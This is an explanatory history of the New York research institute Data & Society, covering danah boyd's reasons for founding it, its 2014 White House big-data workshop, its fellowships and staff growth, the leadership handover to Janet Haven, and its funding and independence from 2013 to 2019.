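# Data &amp; Society: its founding by danah boyd and its early years, 2013 to 2019

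## Why did danah boyd found Data &amp; Society?

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute in New York that studies how what it calls "data-centric technologies" affect society. These are systems that depend on collecting and analysing data, including artificial intelligence. The staff publish research and try to bring the findings to the people who design and regulate such systems. Data & Society (2022) listed the abuses it had in mind: invasion of privacy, new tools of discrimination, and lost opportunity for individuals and communities. danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, started the institute in 2013 with a gift from the company, and it opened to the public in 2014. She writes her name in lower case, which is also its legal spelling according to Georgetown University, where she later held a visiting post.

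### From online networks to big data

boyd trained as a computer scientist. She took her first degree at Brown University in 2000 and a master's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2002. At MIT she drew maps of who wrote to whom by email and on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. In an interview with ACM (2022), the professional society for computing, she recalled that the amount one could learn from these traces both fascinated and disturbed her, and that this drew her into research on privacy. Soon afterwards she and Jeffrey Heer were charting the friendships on Friendster, an early social network site.

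For her doctorate at Berkeley, which she finished in 2008, she turned to ethnography, studying American teenagers by observing and talking with them at length in their own surroundings. When she joined Microsoft's research laboratory in New England in 2009, she told Knies in *boyd: Taking the Pulse of Social Networks* that she had meant to leave social network sites behind, but then the teenagers moved onto MySpace. Many adults, she said, took these sites for places to meet strangers, while the young people she studied mostly used them to talk to friends they already had. An outsider who sees only the activity on a site can easily misunderstand it, and boyd's objections to big data a few years later start from much the same point.

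In April 2010 boyd gave a talk on privacy and big data, according to her curriculum vitae of June 2013 (boyd, 2013). In September 2011 she and the media scholar Kate Crawford presented *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011) at a symposium in Oxford. They published a developed version in a journal the next year, by which time both worked at Microsoft Research.

### *Critical Questions for Big Data*

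People usually defined big data by its size and variety. NYU Law's *“Big Data” discussion features experts from NYU and the White House* (2014) describes data too broad and complex for conventional methods. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) thought size was the wrong test, because people called all the Twitter messages on a topic big data but not an old census, even though the census was larger. They thought the capacity to search, combine and cross-reference data was what was new. They defined big data as an interplay of technology (the computing power to gather and link large data sets), analysis (finding patterns in them to support economic, social or legal claims) and mythology (the widespread belief that large data sets give higher, more objective knowledge).

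The six provocations mostly challenge the mythology of big data. boyd and Crawford first argue that big data changes what counts as knowledge. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had written in 2008 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and theories of human behaviour could be discarded. boyd and Crawford disagree, and add that the tools narrow the questions researchers ask. Twitter and Facebook had poor archives and search functions, so researchers tended to study very recent events.

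They also argue that claims to objectivity are misleading, because people have to decide which attributes to count, which to drop when cleaning the data, and what a result means. Large data sets can also produce patterns by chance. For example, one analyst found a strong correlation between the S&P 500 share index and butter production in Bangladesh.

Their most detailed example illustrates their third provocation, that bigger data are not always better. In it, a researcher counts topics on Twitter to find out what people are talking about.

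- Twitter users are a particular subset of people, and accounts are not the same thing as users. One person may run several accounts, several people may share one, and software runs others. By the company's own figure, 40 percent of active users signed in just to read.
- If Twitter strips out messages with spam or pornography, the topic counts are wrong before the researcher begins.
- Very few researchers could get the full public stream, known as the firehose. Most worked with about 10 percent of public tweets or about 1 percent, and they could not tell how the company drew the sample. It might have been random, or the first few thousand messages of each hour, or messages from one corner of the network.

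Collecting more tweets does not fix these problems, since a larger sample drawn in the same way has the same bias. boyd and Crawford ask researchers to state the limits of their data and of the questions it can answer, but they do not conclude that such research is worthless. They contrast it with a study of a single worker, a vault inspector at a hydroelectric company, that changed how scholars thought about information in the workplace.

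The remaining provocations concern meaning, consent and access. Data lose their meaning out of context. Phone records may show that someone spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but that does not mean the colleagues matter more. Using data is also not ethical just because they are accessible. In 2006 a Harvard-based group began collecting the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students without their knowledge, and later released the data as anonymous. Other researchers soon found that they could identify parts of the data set. Companies also decide who sees their data, which divides scholars into those with access and those without. A researcher who depends on a company for access may avoid questions the company would dislike.

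The examples show that these errors happen, but boyd and Crawford don't estimate how often. They grant that many scholars who used Twitter were careful about its limits, while news coverage was not. They were also writing mainly about academic research on social media, and only briefly discuss the broader question of what companies and governments do to people with data, which the institute took up.

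### The reasons boyd gave

boyd has explained her purpose several times, and the emphasis shifts with the date. The earliest account is boyd's email *Data & Society: Call for Fellows* (2013), which she sent on 11 December 2013 to a mailing list connected with Harvard's Berkman Center, where she was a fellow. The reason she gives there is the problems themselves. Technology built around data was raising social, technical, ethical, legal and policy issues, and the institute would address them. She called it a "think/do tank", meaning a body that does research and also convenes people and acts on the findings. She wanted entrepreneurs, activists and journalists as well as researchers, and she asked for people who could see opportunities as well as challenges in access to data. The following May, Data & Society (2014) described the goal as making sure "that we have the right frameworks" for the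 social, cultural and ethical issues.

Looking back in 2022, boyd gave ACM a fuller explanation. Before the institute existed, she said, individual researchers were doing excellent work in different disciplines and institutions, and she wanted to connect them so that they would have more effect on the wider debate. She said research on privacy in particular needed several disciplines at once. She hoped that people with different ideas of what counts as knowledge would find where they agreed and say clearly where their disagreements came from. She also wanted to empower decision-makers and strengthen the network of people thinking critically about sociotechnical systems, meaning technologies considered together with the people, organisations and rules that make them work. In September 2024, she gave a talk titled "Creating a Field" at the institute's tenth-anniversary event. In an interview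 that November, published in *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), she said that she had a habit of building networks and that Data & Society was in many ways an example of that.

A founder's memory of her motives can change over nine years to fit what the organisation became. The 2013 email supports much of boyd's later account, since it also describes an eclectic network of people who would engage one another. It does not include the complaint that scholars were scattered, or the word "independent", although Janet Haven, the executive director, put independence first in 2022 when she credited boyd with seeing the need for such an organisation. The 2012 paper is better evidence because boyd wrote it before there was an institute to justify. She and Crawford argued that computer scientists and social scientists both had valuable perspectives, and that dependence on companies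 for data discourages awkward questions. It is a fair guess that boyd, who worked inside such a company, drew a practical conclusion from her own argument, but she does not say so in any of these accounts.

### 2013 or 2014?

Sources give two different years for the founding because setting up the institute took about a year. boyd wrote in December 2013 that she had been working on it for six months, so she began in about June. Her curriculum vitae of 24 June 2013 lists current appointments at Microsoft, New York University (NYU), Harvard and the University of New South Wales, but does not mention the institute. According to *danah boyd*, a profile on Data & Society's website, she joined the board in 2013 and was its president from that year until 2022.

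John Palfrey, a legal scholar who later became president of the MacArthur Foundation, was a founding member of the board and served until 2017. He and boyd had worked together on a 2009 report about children's safety online and a 2011 paper about parents who help their children lie to Facebook. Anil Dash, a technology entrepreneur, was also a founding board member. He left in January 2022 after eight years, according to Data & Society (2022), so his term began around the beginning of 2014.

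Data & Society put out a call for fellows in December 2013. Boing Boing's *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* immediately reported that boyd "has founded" the institute, though she had just written that the launch was a few months away. The institute held its first event on 17 March 2014. On 18 June, Data & Society (2014) introduced the first fellows, who were to start that summer.

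boyd herself gives 2013. Data & Society's *Foreseeable Futures at 10* (2024), the programme for the anniversary event, has 2014 as the founding year and, a few pages on, has Palfrey joining the board in 2013. The announcement of 2022 offers the neatest way to reconcile them, with the idea in 2013 and the "public launch" in 2014.

### The event of 17 March 2014

The institute's first event was part of a White House review. On 17 January 2014 President Barack Obama opened a discussion of US intelligence programmes, privacy and big data, and appointed his counsellor John Podesta to report on the subject. In February Wong (2014), the deputy chief technology officer, announced public events to inform the review. MIT would cover the technical side of privacy, and Berkeley would cover law and policy. NYU and Data & Society, which did not yet have any fellows, would cover the social, cultural and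 ethical side.

boyd (2024), in *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation*, gives the title of the event as "The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of 'Big Tech'". That is a slip of memory. The original page, Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of “Big Data”* (2014), has "Big Data", and so does the grant record in the Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*. boyd has remarked that the terms in her field keep changing: "big data" was the word when she created the institute, and people now say "AI".

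Data & Society, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and NYU's Information Law Institute hosted the event. boyd organised it with help from Crawford, Helen Nissenbaum of NYU and Geoffrey Bowker of the University of California, Irvine. The White House's *More Big (Data) Ideas* (2014) describes a full-day workshop that ended with a public session. Wong gave the keynote there, and Dash chaired a panel with Crawford, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and speakers from the New York City schools and MasterCard.

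Participants had primers, short papers that set out a topic and its open questions. There were six topics:

| Primer | A question it raised |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability | How can journalists and others hold algorithms to account when markets and regulation may not be enough? |
| Data Supply Chains | Who answers for data as it passes from one organisation to another? |
| Inequalities and Asymmetries | What follows if security agencies can use data better than schools or social services can? |
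| Inferences and Connections | What rights do relatives have when someone else's DNA implicates them? |
| Interpretation Gone Wrong | What help do people need to read data that is newly open to them? |
| Predicting Human Behavior | What protection should people have when a prediction affects their job, health care or treatment by the police? |

Several of these topics continue the 2012 paper, particularly those on interpretation, unequal access and inferred relationships. In the paper, accountability is mainly something researchers owe to their field and to the people they study, but at the event it meant checks on governments and corporations.

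The primer *Data Supply Chains* (Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd, 2014) illustrates the method. Kneese and colleagues point out that data, unlike factory goods, often stays with the seller after it is sold, so it is hard to say who owns it. In one of their cases, a father received an advertisement from the retailer OfficeMax with the words "daughter killed in car crash" on the envelope. The company blamed the supplier of a mailing list. Kneese and colleagues think the information most likely came from public death records or insurance data, neither of which was collected for advertising. In another case, the retailer Target used purchases such as cocoa butter and calcium pills to work out which customers were expecting a baby. When Target saw that its advertisements gave this away, it mixed them with others. Kneese and colleagues ask whether such concealment is any more ethical than open targeting.

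Kneese and colleagues see benefits as well as harms in such uses. People get discounts from them, and users of fitness trackers may want their doctors or medical researchers to have the data. They also doubt whether "creepiness", the word people often use for their discomfort, is a reliable sign of a wrong, since the feeling may fade within months while the practice continues. In one of the day's presentations, Mark Latonero of CCLP, a research centre at the University of Southern California, described how data from chat rooms and online advertisements can help identify human traffickers and their victims.

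Podesta's group published its report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, on 1 May 2014. Data & Society wrote the same day that its event was one of the gatherings that helped inform the review, and particularly welcomed the report's discussion of discrimination and imbalances of power. The March workshop had covered both subjects, but the reviewers also heard from companies, government agencies, privacy advocates and other academics, so the overlap is weak evidence that the workshop led to their inclusion. The event did give the new institute a hearing in a presidential review before its first fellows arrived.

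## How did twelve fellows become a staff of fifty, and who led it?

Data & Society opened in 2014 with twelve fellows, who joined for a fixed term to work on their own projects. About five years later it had a staff of around fifty. The growth came from hiring, since the institute sought a dozen fellows at most in its calls of 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2017. boyd led the institute in its early years. Janet Haven, who came from a large foundation, took over daily operations as executive director in September 2017, and boyd continued to head the board until 2022.

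### The terms offered in 2013

Data & Society's *Fellowships* (2013), an advertisement dated the day after boyd's email to the Berkman list, gives the terms of the first fellowship. The institute wanted about 8 to 12 people from different fields, who might be academics on leave, postdoctoral researchers, or practitioners who wanted to try a new path. Each had to propose a project that would reach a broad audience, such as a white paper, an event or a piece of technology. The suggested questions included how people might donate their own data to research and what complications arise in regulating algorithms. Fellows would work at the institute in Manhattan and join in weekly activities, usually full time for a year, though the institute was open to other arrangements.

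The institute would negotiate pay, benefits and project costs with each fellow rather than set a standard stipend, and the offer depended on what it could raise for that person or project. Applicants had to write a page on the resources they had and needed. The institute encouraged them to bring their own funding and promised to help them look for more.

Such terms favour people who already have an income. A professor on paid leave or an employee on loan from a company could accept a year in Manhattan on a small stipend. Someone with no employer and no savings had to apply without knowing what the institute would pay, and people who know what to ask for tend to do better in negotiations. But the institute could give the most money to whoever needed it most. According to the June 2014 announcement, ten of the twelve people it chose had a university, an employer or an organisation of their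 own. This is consistent with the terms favouring people with an income but doesn't prove it, since the announcement doesn't give the stipends or describe the unsuccessful applicants.

### The first twelve

The fellows Data & Society introduced that June had little in common apart from an interest in data. Karen Levy was a doctoral candidate in sociology at Princeton with a law degree. She studied how digital tools enforce laws and rules, and how people come to accept electronic surveillance as a normal part of organisations and relationships. Ingrid Burrington was an artist who wrote, made maps and told jokes. She planned research and public events on how computer systems perceive people, and how that changes the way people see themselves.

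Tim Hwang, a partner in the law firm and technology consultancy Robot Robot & Hwang, was to lead an effort to develop general policy principles for intelligent systems in fields as different as warfare, medicine and the capital markets. Lani Cossette was a senior attorney at Microsoft, the company whose gift had started the institute. She intended to record the experiences of entrepreneurs whose privacy-protecting services challenged the internet's main business model, advertising targeted by people's behaviour. The class also included a librarian, a historian of public health, and an editor at the news site Quartz who wanted to use fiction to explain data issues to the public.

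The fellows could introduce the institute to many professions at once, but they could not easily sustain a line of research, because each had a separate project and most would leave after a year. The institute seems to have expected this, since the 2013 advertisement also said it would be looking for researchers to work on funded projects.

Some of the twelve stayed involved with the institute. Mark Latonero, who had spoken at the March 2014 event, joined as a fellow and was a full-time paid researcher by the fiscal year that ended in May 2016. Burrington was on the staff list for 2018 and 2019. Levy, by then a professor, sat on the committee that began looking for a new director of research in 2021.

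### How the fellowship changed

In its call for a second class, Data & Society (2014) still described a full-time year as typical, but it accepted part-time fellows who could commit to Thursdays. It listed the usual support as about $30,000, which some fellows took as a stipend and others as research assistance or event costs.

By the fourth class, the fellowship had become a part-time post. *Data & Society Fellows (applications due Dec 19)* (boyd, 2016) offered ten-month terms, from September to June, at one or two days a week. A year later, *Data & Society Call for 2018-2019 Fellows* (boyd, 2017) dropped the one-day option.

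| Class | Fellows sought | Time | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 8 to 12 (12 joined) | Usually full time for a year | Negotiated case by case |
| 2015 | About 4 to 8 new fellows | Usually full time for a year, part time possible | Typically about $30,000 |
| 2017–18 | 8 to 12 | One or two days a week for ten months | $12,500 or $25,000, plus up to $5,000 in project costs |
| 2018–19 | 8 to 10 (7 joined) | Two days a week for ten months | $25,000, plus approved project costs |

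The later terms were clearer and paid more per day of work. A $25,000 stipend for two days a week comes to about $290 a day, compared with about $115 if $30,000 had to cover a full-time year. But fellows now needed another income for the other three days, so the arrangement suited people with flexible work within reach of New York. Applicants from abroad had to obtain their own visas.

The institute also became more specific about who the fellowship was for. In 2013 and 2014, postdoctoral researchers could apply to be fellows. By late 2016 they had a separate programme inside the research team, and boyd advised scholars that the fellowship was best for independent researchers and faculty on sabbatical. The 2017 call had four categories: artists, computer and data scientists, faculty, and "bridge" fellows, who would bring a question from their employer and take what they learned back to it.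 Faculty, whom boyd said the institute was now "intentionally accepting", had to be at least three years past their doctorate, and their projects had to contribute to research that the institute's staff were already doing.

Seven fellows came for 2018–19, slightly fewer than Data & Society had sought in its call. They were the labour organiser Veronica Avila, the criminal justice lawyer Cynthia Conti-Cook, the sociologist Jessie Daniels, the artist Stephanie Dinkins, the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet, the privacy scholar Jasmine McNealy and the policy adviser Mutale Nkonde. In its report on that period, Data & Society describes none of them as a computer or data scientist, although it had reserved a category for such people in the call.

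### Researchers on the payroll

In 2013 the institute called fellows its "heart and soul" and expected them to help decide what it would become. By 2016 boyd wanted fellows who would take their work to audiences outside their own field and collaborate with the institute's researchers. She was warning applicants that the fellowship was not for people who wanted a year of focused, independent research.

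By 2017–2018, employed researchers and postdocs had taken over the core of Data & Society's research, leading the work and writing most of the reports. The *Annual Report 2017–2018* divides this research into four tracks: media manipulation, labour, health, and the social effects of AI. It lists the fellows programme separately, under "engagement", with public talks and workshops. Fellows still contributed to core projects, but their main job was to connect the institute with other professions.

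The institute did not explain this change in these calls and reports, so the possible reasons given here are inferred. An interview study of a hundred workers, of the kind the labour team published in this period, is hard to finish in ten months at two days a week. Employees can also stay with a subject and train newcomers. However, the institute has to find their salaries every year, whereas a fellow may arrive with a grant or keep another job.

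The staff numbers need some care, because the available figures count different groups of people:

- The tax return for June 2015 to May 2016 gives 22 employees, according to Siviq's *Data & Society Research Institute Inc*, a web page that presents the return's data.
- In November 2016 boyd put the "cohort" at about 35. This meant the fellows, the postdocs and the in-house research team.
- In December 2017 she put the cohort at about 45. With 8 to 10 fellows, that would leave about 35 researchers and postdocs.
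- The report on June 2018 to December 2019 opens with a letter in which Haven writes that "we are a team of 50".

Haven's letter discusses the COVID-19 pandemic, so she wrote it in 2020, after the period the report covers. The staff list in the same report has 52 names. It includes Stacy Abder, whose post as chief operations officer ended in September 2019, so it probably lists everyone who worked there at some point in those nineteen months. Fifty is therefore a fair round number for the end of the decade, but not an exact count for any date in 2019. It was also close to a peak, since Data & Society (2022) gave "some forty" in October 2022 and the figure for 2024 was about 45.

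The fastest hiring seems to have come in fiscal 2018, when total salary spending rose by nearly two-thirds. Haven became executive director early that year. When the board appointed her, Anil Dash praised her "astute stewardship of recent growth", so the expansion had begun while she was still in charge of programmes.

### Before Haven

Nobody seems to have held the title of executive director before Haven. The best evidence is Form 990, the public financial return that US nonprofits file each year. ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute* collects these returns and lists the officers and best-paid employees for each year. It lists no names for fiscal 2014, and for fiscal 2015 only the three board members, boyd, Dash and John Palfrey, all unpaid. Haven is the first executive director listed, in fiscal 2018. Because the lists include unpaid officers, an earlier executive director would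 probably have appeared on them.

boyd was president throughout and, by her own account, the person in charge. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, she called Data & Society an institute "that I ran for a decade". The return for fiscal 2016, which she signed, puts her work for the institute at one hour a week. Dash and Palfrey have the same figure, so it is more likely to be a nominal entry for board members than a measure of what the founder did.

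Seth Young and Abder handled much of the practical work. Young helped to start the institute and, according to his Data & Society profile, worked on operations, communications, programmes, strategy and leadership before becoming an adviser. His last staff title was director of special projects. Abder was director of operations by fiscal 2016. Both worked 40 hours a week, according to that year's return. Most likely, boyd set the direction while Young, Abder and others kept the institute running, but these records don't show how they divided the decisions.

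### The handover, 2016 to 2018

Haven joined in February 2016 as the institute's first director of programs. She had worked for technology start-ups in Central Europe, then spent more than a decade in the information programme of the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network set up by George Soros. There she oversaw funding for work on technology, human rights and government accountability, so unlike boyd, a researcher, she knew the field as a funder. The institute expected her to shape its overall strategy from the start (Data & Society, *Welcoming Janet Haven*, 2016). In an interview with ACM, Haven recalled that when she joined she was interested in how to connect the research to policy debates.

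Haven later became director of programs and strategy, and on 12 September 2017 Data & Society named her executive director. boyd would work closely with her and "continue to focus on governance, outreach, and new research opportunities". The word "continue" suggests that Haven was already doing much of the management.

From then on, Haven ran the institute from day to day, while boyd headed the board of directors, which oversees the organisation's integrity, strategy and finances and guides its leadership. The board was also growing from the three voting members it had in fiscal 2016. Catherine Bracy, who ran an organisation for fairness in the technology economy, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson had joined by May 2017. Alexander Macgillivray, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, then replaced Palfrey as secretary. The larger board made the institute less dependent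 on its founder, although boyd remained a board member and an active researcher there.

In Haven's first year, the institute held what it called its first "strategic planning sprint" to make sure that research findings reached the people who shape technology. The planning ended in December 2018 with another appointment. On 5 December, Data & Society (2018) named the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute its first director of research, starting in January 2019. Amrute was an associate professor at the University of Washington and had written a prize-winning book about race and class among Indian computer programmers in Berlin. Her job was to mentor the growing research team, work out how it should engage with outside collaborators, and develop a broader vision for the research with boyd.

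Amrute was the first director of research but not the first person to manage research. The fiscal 2018 return lists Shana Kimball as managing director of research. The two roles differed partly in academic standing. Data & Society's *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role* (2021) describes the directorship as a rotating post for senior, tenured academics from different disciplines. The 2018 announcement does not mention rotation, so the institute may have settled on it later. Amrute held the post until summer 2021, when Jenna Burrell of Berkeley took over. The institute planned a one-year term for her, but the fiscal 2023 return still lists her as director of research.

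Amrute arrived in January 2019 and Abder's post ended that September, but the leadership did not otherwise change that year. The returns for fiscal 2018, 2019 and 2020 all list Haven as executive director and boyd as unpaid president.

### boyd's return to research

boyd has linked her withdrawal from daily work to her wish to do research. In August 2022 she told ACM that she had decided "a few years ago" to go back to being a researcher, and that her remaining role was on the board. She did not give a year or say whether the decision came before Haven's appointment.

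She went back to her study of the US census, which had begun around the time of the handover. In *Joyfully Geeking Out*, boyd (2020) recalled joining a council in 2015 that advised the Commerce Department on data. She knew little then about how the federal government worked. She began helping officials at the Census Bureau, which is part of the department. In the boyd and Doyuran interview, she dated the project to 2016, the year Haven arrived. She wanted to know what makes people accept data as legitimate, and she was thinking about the data that AI systems depend on.

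She told Hendrix how this became a study of the census. She had told the officials she was glad to help but needed to get back to research on the legitimacy of data. The head of the bureau replied that they had been working on that problem for 230 years, and invited her to do her research there. As an ethnographer, boyd asked to attend any meeting she wanted, and he agreed. She expected the census to be a small part of a larger project, but spent four years on fieldwork inside the bureau.

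In 2019 the Sloan Foundation awarded Data & Society $225,000 for historical case studies of how people come to question the legitimacy of census data, with boyd as the investigator, according to the foundation's grant record, *Data & Society Research Institute* (2019). So for part of this period boyd was working on a funded project at an institute that Haven managed, while leading the board that Haven answered to. Such overlaps are common when founders stay on, but they make it harder to say when boyd stopped "running" the institute. Her decade fits the years from 2013 to 2022 if it means leading the board, but she was in charge of daily work for at most about four years before Haven's appointment.

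On 4 October 2022 the institute announced that Charlton McIlwain of New York University had succeeded boyd as president, though the tax return dates the change to August. She stayed on the board as a director until March 2023, when her term ended and she chose not to renew it. She then became an adviser to the institute and later a professor of communication at Cornell University.

The census study became a book, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, which the University of Chicago Press published on 24 September 2026. It follows the civil servants who carried out the 2020 census during a pandemic, while politicians fought over the budget, the schedule and the statisticians' methods. On her page for the book, boyd uses the term "Jenga politics" for the way political operatives and others weaken the administration by removing support and adding requirements. The title recalls the argument she and Kate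 Crawford made in 2012 that people have to decide what to count before any data exist. Haven spoke at one of the launch events, an online discussion at Data & Society.

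## Who paid for it, and how independent was it?

Microsoft paid to start Data & Society, and foundations and a federal agency began funding its work within about a year. By fiscal 2019 Microsoft had stopped giving, and the institute took in $6.86 million that year, nearly all of it in contributions. There is more evidence that donors influenced what the institute chose to study than that they influenced its findings.

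### The Microsoft money

Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* calls the 2013 gift from Microsoft "generous" and dates the company's final grant to 2017. Neither the statement nor Data & Society's published list of funders who gave more than $10,000 includes amounts. The list's two entries for 2013 are Microsoft Research, the division where boyd worked, and Microsoft Corporation, whose support ran to 2015. The corporation appears again in 2014 and 2016, and both appear in 2017. Microsoft's funding therefore covered every year from 2013 to 2017.

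The size and terms of these gifts do not appear to be public. Nonprofits of this kind can leave donors' names off the public copy of Form 990, and ProPublica's summaries show only totals. In its first year, fiscal 2014, Data & Society received $1,367,500 in contributions. Microsoft, the only funder listed for 2013, cannot have given more than that in the fiscal year. It may have given less, and part of its gift may have come later.

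Truthdig's *The Farce of Microsoft's Anti-Racism and the Capture of Academia*, a later attack on the company's influence over scholars, says boyd founded the institute "exclusively with Microsoft money". That fits the list of funders for 2013, but the list for 2014 has twelve other funders.

### The first grants

Most of the early grants with published terms paid for particular projects. The MacArthur Foundation made the two largest. Data & Society announced one of them, for work on intelligent systems, in September 2014. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the National Science Foundation's award.

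| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Foundation | 2014 | Not stated | A workshop on the social, cultural and ethical dimensions of big data |
| National Science Foundation | April 2014 | $299,840 | A council on the ethics of big data research |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2014 | $400,000 over 28 months | Legal, economic and cultural effects of "intelligent systems", software that exercises judgment in place of people |
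| MacArthur Foundation | 2014 | $875,000 over 42 months | Privacy and trust in "connected learning", an approach to education |
| Ford Foundation | July 2014 | $50,000 | Collaboration between civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers |
| Ford Foundation | November 2014 | $100,000 | The same |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2015 | $25,000 | Two papers on who controls the public sphere in the age of algorithms |
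| Sloan Foundation | 2015 | $49,975 | How computer scientists handle privacy, ethics and access to data, and how research libraries might help |

The second Sloan grant paid for a study of a gap in scientists' training. Data & Society (2015) explained that neither computer science courses nor the boards that review research on people sufficiently covered the risks of new and complex data sets.

boyd's reputation probably helped to attract this money. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* pointed out in January 2015 that a MacArthur programme had already funded her doctoral research. It also reported that both large MacArthur grants came from a scheme for new and unproven work, which typically made about five awards a year.

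Other funders in 2014 included the Gates Foundation, the Knight Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Samsung's Accelerator. The list also includes IST Research, which LittleSis, a volunteer-edited database, describes as a defence contractor working on psychological operations and cybersecurity. The list does not give the amount or purpose of that money.

### Income and spending

The tax returns show how quickly the institute grew. Net assets are what it owned, minus what it owed, at the end of May.

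| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 2015 | 3.42 | 1.77 | 2.80 |
| 2016 | 4.90 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| 2017 | 4.78 | 4.01 | 4.78 |
| 2018 | 7.18 | 5.15 | 8.32 |
| 2019 | 6.86 | 5.70 | 9.48 |

Between fiscal 2015, the institute's first full year of work, and fiscal 2019, revenue doubled and spending slightly more than tripled. The increases are larger measured from fiscal 2014, with revenue five times as high by fiscal 2019 and spending 27 times as high, but the spending figure exaggerates the growth because the institute had barely opened in fiscal 2014. The largest jump in revenue, about 50 percent, came in fiscal 2018, and revenue then fell by about 4 percent.

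Every year, the institute took in more than it spent. One reason may be that US nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant as income when the donor commits to it, and spend it later. In fiscal 2018 net assets rose by $3.54 million, although the surplus was $2.03 million. The summary figures do not show the source of the other $1.51 million, which may be a correction to earlier accounts.

At the fiscal 2019 rate of spending, the institute's net assets would have lasted about 20 months. That is a comfortable reserve for an organization that depends on gifts, and it makes it easier to turn down a donor. But some of the money was probably reserved for particular projects or later years.

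### The funders by 2018 and 2019

Data & Society's list of funders has 13 entries for 2014 and 15 for 2019. The bigger changes were that Microsoft left and some of the large foundations began to give general support, which the institute could spend on any of its work.

MacArthur moved most clearly from funding projects to giving general support. In 2014 and 2015 it funded only projects. From 2016 to 2019 it gave about $1.07 million, of which $1 million was general support, in grants of $400,000 in 2016 and $600,000 in 2018. The Ford Foundation gave $500,000 in October 2016 for a single initiative on data and civil rights. In August 2019 it gave $650,000 for general support, and it added $100,000 in March 2020.

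Funders continued to support specific projects. The Hewlett Foundation's *Data & Society* records a three-year, $600,000 grant awarded in July 2018 for the institute's research on media manipulation. In 2019 MacArthur gave $41,000 for a study of wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York, and Sloan funded boyd's census research.

In its report for June 2018 to December 2019, Data & Society thanked 12 supporters for 2018 and 16 for 2019. Besides those foundations, they included the National Science Foundation, the American Council of Learned Societies and the publisher Sage. Grants from MacArthur, one of the institute's most regular donors, totaled about $2.4 million from 2014 to 2019, roughly 8 percent of the $28.5 million in revenue that the institute reported up to May 2019. Outsiders cannot calculate Microsoft's share.

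Data & Society also continued to receive money connected with technology companies after 2017. The Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016, funded it in 2018. Luminate, a regular supporter, is part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The institute's list of funders also has an "Anonymous" entry for every year from 2016 to 2019. The institute now says that it must know who its donors are but will keep their names from the public if they ask. This lets its staff, but not readers, check for conflicts of interest.

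### Influence over findings

In its annual report for 2017–2018, which still thanks Microsoft, Data & Society said it refused funding that would affect its ability "to pursue work free of external interference". Data & Society's *Our Supporters* keeps that wording. In the next report, the institute went further and said it chose its own projects and methods and made its own publishing decisions. It also said it published its tax returns and audited accounts every year.

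Neither report describes a procedure for enforcing these promises. The accounts show how much the institute received in total but not how much came from each donor.

Even so, there is little sign that donors changed Data & Society's conclusions. Truthdig, which is very hostile to boyd, cites no report that Microsoft altered or stopped. This is weak evidence, because outsiders rarely see drafts or abandoned projects, but a critic who found such a case would have had good reason to use it.

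Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, reported a disclosure problem at the Oxford Internet Institute, where two papers by its researchers on algorithmic accountability did not acknowledge money from DeepMind, Google's AI company. The institute replied that business supplied only a small part of its funding and that the same researchers had recently written papers critical of the industry. Google said that academics it funded often published work it disagreed with. Williams does not mention Data & Society, which could have given much the same answers. These are reasonable answers to the charge that companies buy conclusions, but weaker ones to Lina Dencik of Cardiff University, who told Williams that such money creates dependency when researchers are under pressure to find outside funding.

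### Influence over the choice of questions

Dencik's worry applies more directly to Data & Society because boyd, its unpaid president, drew a salary from Microsoft throughout, and Microsoft's products fell within the institute's subject. The warning she and Crawford gave in 2012 about depending on companies for data applies to depending on them for a salary too. The first class of fellows also included a Microsoft attorney.

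*The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019, criticized such ties. Its author had worked for more than a year in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. He argued that technology companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild rules that required technical adjustments, but opposed laws that would restrict or ban a product. By paying for research on "ethical AI" and "fair" algorithms, they drew academics towards technical adjustments and away from bans. A company can do this without changing any results, by funding people whose questions already suit it.

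The article gives Data & Society as an example of an organisation headed by a current or former technology executive, "directed by a Microsoft researcher and initially funded by a Microsoft grant". It is right about the grant, but Haven had taken over from boyd two years earlier, and boyd was a researcher at Microsoft, not an executive. boyd still led the board, however, so the conflict of interest remained.

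Most of the evidence in the article concerns other bodies, especially the Partnership on AI. The author and his colleagues objected to a statement the Partnership drafted in 2018 on software that scores defendants before trial, because they thought it treated a question about whether to jail people as a problem of better data. The Partnership helped to fund Data & Society that year. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a fund that The Intercept also criticises, helped to fund it in 2017–2018. The Initiative's donors included Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which suggests that it was hard to work on this subject without technology money.

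Truthdig makes the narrower charge that boyd kept silent about a surveillance system Microsoft built with the New York police while promoting her institute's criticism of other companies. The work the institute highlighted for 2018 and 2019 included studies of Uber and YouTube but none of Microsoft. An innocent explanation is that the institute was studying gig work and online propaganda, and those companies were central to these topics. It also published research on big data in policing in 2017–2018, so it did not avoid that subject. The choice of companies is consistent with Truthdig's charge but does not prove it.

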